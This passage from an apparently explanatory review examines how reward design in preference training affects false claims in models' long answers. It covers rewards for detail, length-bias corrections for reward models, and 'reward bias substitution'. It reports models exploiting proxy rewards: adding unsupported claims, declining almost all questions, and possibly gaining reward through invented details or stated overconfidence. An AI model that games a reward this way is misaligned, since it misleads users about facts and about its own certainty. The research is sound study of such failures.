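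Amatya and colleagues found more extreme cases. One method they tested gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Several of their training runs ended with the model declining at least 97% of questions. Another method, built around short answers, reduced biographies to an average of 0.4 supported claims and had the highest precision of the methods they compared.

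### Rewarding facts the model already knows

Models might include less detail because they can't identify which of their facts are reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reward a model for stating facts it had already learned. For each question, they sampled eight answers from the original model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and turned the supported ones into a checklist of about eleven facts. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a scorer that rates the truthfulness of new claims without looking them up.

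One version of the reward scored answers on stating facts on the checklist and not contradicting them. Another used only the average truthfulness score, and a third combined the two. The counts of supported and unsupported claims below are estimates from the published precision and recall. They may be too low, because recall stops rising once an answer has enough supported claims.

| Reward (Qwen2.5-14B) | LongWiki: supported / unsupported | LongWiki: precision | LongFact: supported / unsupported | LongFact: precision |
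|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21 / 27 | 43.5% | 39 / 18 | 68.5% |
| Checklist only | 22 / 29 | 42.4% | 47 / 23 | 67.2% |
| Truthfulness only | 12 / 5 | 72.4% | 41 / 11 | 79.3% |
| Both | 22 / 18 | 55.2% | 50 / 21 | 70.4% |

The checklist reward gives no credit for false claims, but it also doesn't penalize false claims about things outside the checklist. This gives the model an incentive to say more, since some of the added claims may match checklist items. Unsupported claims rose slightly on both sets.

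Adding the truthfulness score raised precision and kept the extra detail. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, it also cut the number of unsupported claims well below the original model's. On LongFact, the model trained with the combined reward made slightly more unsupported claims than the original model, despite its higher precision. The truthfulness scorer correctly classified 83% of claims in a test with equal numbers of true and false ones, so it may have missed some of the remaining errors.

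The researchers also rewarded the number of claims alongside FActScore, starting from a version of the model that had learned to reason. Compared with rewarding FActScore alone, this raised supported claims on LongFact from about 26 to 42 and unsupported ones from about 7 to 13. On LongWiki, supported claims rose from about 15 to 20 and unsupported ones from about 8 to 15. Unsupported claims increased by roughly 80% in both cases, even though the reward still included FActScore.

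### When detail is not the explanation

Models can also become less accurate without giving more correct detail. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with similar models that don't.

| | Precision | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
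| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ gave more detail than Qwen 2.5 but with lower precision, as one would expect if it had learned to produce fuller answers. It made only 0.6 more supported claims per biography, while its precision was 15.5%, compared with 26.5% for Qwen 2.5. This implies about thirty more unsupported claims in each.

DeepSeek-R1 made fewer supported claims than DeepSeek-V3, and its precision, the share of claims that were supported, was also lower. Dividing supported claims by precision suggests that R1 made slightly more claims in total, about 59 compared with 55. At V3's precision, the four extra claims would have added about two unsupported ones, but R1 made about eight more unsupported claims than V3, so most of the increase must have another cause. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming neglects factual accuracy,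 but they didn't test this.

GPT-4o chose the reasoning model's answer over its counterpart's 68.0% of the time for QwQ and 55.0% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Training on these choices would therefore have favoured the less accurate model in each pair.

### What the results say about the two hypotheses

Checking removed many false claims even when detail was still rewarded, as the limited-checking hypothesis predicts. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the model with the strongest reward for detail still made fewer unsupported claims than the original model. The checked data had a similar effect on Gemma-2B in the one-round comparison.

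The 57% increase at $\lambda = 0.1$ and the near doubling of unsupported claims in Gemma-2B after three rounds are both evidence for the separate-cause hypothesis. This evidence is limited because most of the added claims were probably true. About 71% of the net increase in claims was supported in the first case, and about 80% in the second.

The results therefore fit the view that both causes contribute. No experiment varied both the quality of checking and the reward for detail, so the results don't show whether the two reinforce each other, as the threshold model predicts.

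The experiments also don't measure how much people value detail. Researchers chose the weight of 0.1 and the 100 claims in F1@100, and the checkers and judges were all models. The experiments show what happens if a rater values detail that much, but human raters might value it less or more.

A test with human raters would need pairs of answers that differ in detail, written by the model to be trained. People would check every claim beforehand, which would cost about $40,000 for 5,000 pairs at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid. A randomly chosen half of the raters would see which claims were false, while the others would judge the same pairs in the usual way. The researchers would then train one copy of the model on each group's choices and have people count the false claims in new answers without knowing which copy wrote them.

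If the copy trained on the choices of raters who saw the errors marked still made more false claims than the original model, the raters' preference for detail would be a cause even when they knew about the errors. The experiment should count near misses separately from invented claims. Marking the errors could make raters stricter than if they had found the errors themselves. A third group of raters, given search tools and plenty of time but no marked errors, would help show how large that effect is.

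## What happens when the reward for length is reduced

Developers can also stop rewarding length without changing how answers are checked. This costs much less than improving the checking, because a program can count words almost for free. If a model writes long answers mainly because its reward model scores them higher, removing that bonus should shorten the answers and remove some false claims. But when raters notice few errors, training still does little to make the model drop false claims rather than true ones.

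A correction for length also treats "27 April 1949" and "the late 1940s" alike, since both have three words.

### Three ways to correct a reward model

*ODIN* (2024) splits the reward into two scores. An ordinary reward model ends in a layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into one number. ODIN has two such layers, one for quality and one for length, and trains their sum to predict which answer raters preferred. It also minimises

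$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

where $r_Q$ and $r_L$ are the two scores, $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is correlation. This makes the length score follow length and the quality score ignore it. Another term keeps the weights of the two layers at right angles, so that they respond to different features. The chat model then trains on the quality score alone.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents FiMi-RM, a method that learns how reward varies with answer length instead of assuming a straight-line relationship. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model. They then train a very small second model to predict the reward from only the number of tokens in each answer. In their experiment, the predicted reward rose steadily up to 100 tokens, more slowly up to 200, and showed no clear pattern after that. Next,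 they train the reward model on the preference data again, with a penalty if its scores correlate with the small model's predictions. They alternate between training the two models so that the small one can pick up any length effect that remains.

The published accuracy figures can be used to estimate how often each reward model chose the longer answer in a pair:

| | Raters | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
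|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 66% | 78% | 73% |
| FiMi-RM (7B model) | 59% | 64% | 55% |

ODIN's quality score had almost no correlation with length across all answers (−0.03), yet it still ranked the longer answer higher more often than raters did. FiMi-RM ranked the longer answer higher slightly less often than raters did. Neither method can distinguish padding from added facts, since padding and added facts both make an answer longer.

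Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, try to separate the effect of length from that of content by rewriting answers. They take pairs in which a longer answer, A, beat a shorter one, B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about the length of B by cutting filler and repetition, and lengthens B to about the length of A, keeping the content of each. If the reward model changes its choice in more than half of the comparisons with these rewrites, they conclude that length decided the original comparison. This happened in 47% of about 50,000 pairs. For these pairs, they train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A.

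The training data also includes pairs of answers with equal length and different content. GPT-4o-mini removes details from an answer or replaces some of its information, and the reward model learns to prefer the original. This could reduce false claims when the rewrite replaced a true fact with a wrong one, because the reward model learns to prefer the accurate answer. But when the rewrite only removed details, the reward model may learn to prefer the more detailed of two equally long answers, even if the details are false.

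### What the studies measured

The main results of these three papers don't include a count of false claims in long answers.

*ODIN* comes closest to testing the chat model's accuracy. It uses the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models trained with ODIN chose the true answer about 34.6% of the time, compared with 33.7% to 33.9% for models trained with an ordinary reward model to write answers of the same length. The difference is small, and choosing from a list is a different task from writing a biography. Eight students also compared answers, but their guidelines did not list factual accuracy among the criteria, which were the user's intent, clarity and precision, relevance, and brevity.

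Zhao, Cai and colleagues measured only answer length and win rates in the chat models they trained with FiMi-RM. The 7B model's answers averaged 140 tokens after DPO on pairs labelled by FiMi-RM, compared with 180 when an ordinary reward model labelled the pairs. GPT-4 chose the shorter answers slightly more often.

Kim and colleagues tested factual accuracy only in the reward model. On the factuality questions of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1%. Their own version of ODIN, another correction for length, scored 30.1%, so such corrections don't reliably make a reward model better at recognising facts. The chat model's answers became 45% shorter, and its win rate after adjusting for length rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Its answers probably contained fewer false claims, but the reduction could be small if the model mostly cut filler.

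### The cost of shorter answers

Correcting the reward for length in the same way on every prompt can make answers worse where people want detail. Bu and colleagues trained chat models using reward models corrected in different ways, then used GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of a model trained without correction. The test prompts came from two groups of preference data, one in which raters had chosen the longer answer and one in which they had not.

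| Correction | Average length (tokens) | Longer answer preferred: wins / losses | Other prompts: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 261 | – | – |
| Training data balanced by length | 125 | 20% / 56% | 30% / 34% |
| ODIN | 206 | 26% / 40% | 30% / 22% |
| Adjusted to the prompt | 228 | 40% / 30% | 34% / 26% |

The last row is the paper's own method. Like ODIN, it has separate scores for quality and length, but another layer adjusts the weight of the length score for each prompt. This reward model also predicted raters' choices slightly better than the uncorrected one (63.2% compared with 62.2%), while ODIN did worse (57.9%). GPT-4o may itself favour longer answers, which would exaggerate how much worse the shortest ones are.

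By the earlier estimates, cutting GPT-4o's biographies from 200 words to 100 removes about nine true claims for every false one. A less accurate model, such as the Vicuna-7B that Bu and colleagues trained, would lose fewer true claims for each false one removed. Still, cutting length is a wasteful way to remove errors if most of the lost claims are true.

### Whether another bias takes over

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting one bias in a reward model can lead training to exploit another. Reward models give higher scores for features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, even when these don't make an answer better. Once length no longer raises the reward, a chat model may still raise it by sounding more confident.

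Developers can easily miss this because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the chat model towards different ones. The paper proves the point with a simplified case. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, the averages change by

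$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

Here $\rho_{LC}$ is the correlation between length and confidence in the chat model's original answers, $\rho_{LQ}$ is the correlation between length and quality in those answers, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. If the model's longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length lowers quality. A test on answers from other sources can't show whether this will happen.

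In this simplified case, reducing the reward for length makes the model more assertive only if its longer answers are less confident than its shorter ones. That is plausible, because expressing doubt takes words. Adding "I'm not certain, but I think" to "she was born on 27 April 1949" almost doubles its length. If the model's longer answers are more confident, the correction makes it less assertive. The paper's definition of substitution covers a change in either direction, so finding substitution doesn't by itself mean that another bias has grown.

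To test the idea, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens the model wrote. They then asked the trained models trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of ordinary answers (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 56% | 52% | 41% |
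| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy on trivia grew from 24 to 43 points. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points and higher confidence for 4, so this is better evidence that the penalty harmed accuracy than that assertiveness replaced length. The size of the harm is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change. Trivia answers are only a few words long, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to false claims in a biography.

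If training did make long answers more assertive, raters might notice even fewer of the remaining errors, since they miss more errors in assertive text.

Correcting for length might also leave a preference for invented detail in place. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model by Wang and others (2026), who rewrote answers without changing their length. The reward model gave higher rewards to versions with made-up supporting details or a fabricated quotation from a named official, although a leading model judge rated them worse. In the composer's biography, replacing a vague sentence about her reputation with an invented prize could earn a higher reward without adding a word. Wang and others caution that a chat model may not learn every bias of its reward model.

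Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on reducing biases in preference training and found that none measured enough other features to rule out substitution. They also retested a correction by Huang, Qiu and others, which subtracts the fitted effect of length from the reward. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The same-prompt correlation matters more for methods such as GRPO, which compare answers to one prompt.

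### Asking for a brief answer

A user can also ask for a short answer. In the experiment by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, this raised the precision of GPT-4o's biographies, where the model could select the facts it was most likely to get right.

Other questions give the model less choice about which facts to include. Suppose someone asks why a composer refused a prize in 1983 that she actually accepted. An accurate answer has to correct the premise, and a helpful one also explains what happened. A model told to reply in one sentence might leave out the correction and invent a reason for the refusal. Brevity could therefore increase errors when the question contains a mistake, even if it reduces them when the model can choose which facts to include.

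Lack of room can't fully explain such an error, because the correction, "She accepted it", takes only three words. The model might also treat a request for brevity as a sign that the user doesn't want the question challenged. Results for biographies may not apply to such questions. *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark that includes tests for hallucination, found that the reliability of leading models varied widely between contexts. Most of its tests consist of a single exchange, and model judges score the answers.

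### Keeping the detail but marking doubt

A model could instead keep an uncertain detail and warn the reader, as in "She was probably born on 27 April 1949, but I'm not sure of the day." The warning makes the answer longer than the bare date would, but lets the reader know what to check.

Reward models tend to discourage expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues measured a penalty for hedged answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Leng and others (2025) that reward models score the same answer higher when it states higher confidence. They also cite evidence that human raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty, so reward models may learn this preference from people.

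Most of this evidence concerns doubt about a whole answer. Raters may react differently to a biography that makes forty claims and marks three dates as doubtful, because the warnings could make the other thirty-seven claims seem more trustworthy.

Even a mild dislike of warnings can matter when raters check poorly. In the earlier example, an exact birth date with a 60% chance of being true earns 1 point if accepted and loses 3 if the rater notices an error. Suppose that adding a warning reduces the gain to 0.7 points and the loss to 1.

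| Share of false claims noticed | Date without warning | Date with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.56 |

With these made-up values, the warning raises the expected rating only if raters notice more than about a third of false claims. If raters didn't mind warnings, the date with a warning would never have a lower expected rating than the date without one. A length penalty makes the warning even less attractive, because the warning adds words.

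Checking every claim doesn't automatically fix this. If a checker ignores the warning, a false date lowers the reward by the same amount whether or not the warning is there. A developer could reduce the penalty for false claims that carry a warning, but the reward would also have to be higher for true claims stated without one. Otherwise the model could attach a warning to every claim, and readers would no longer know which claims to check.
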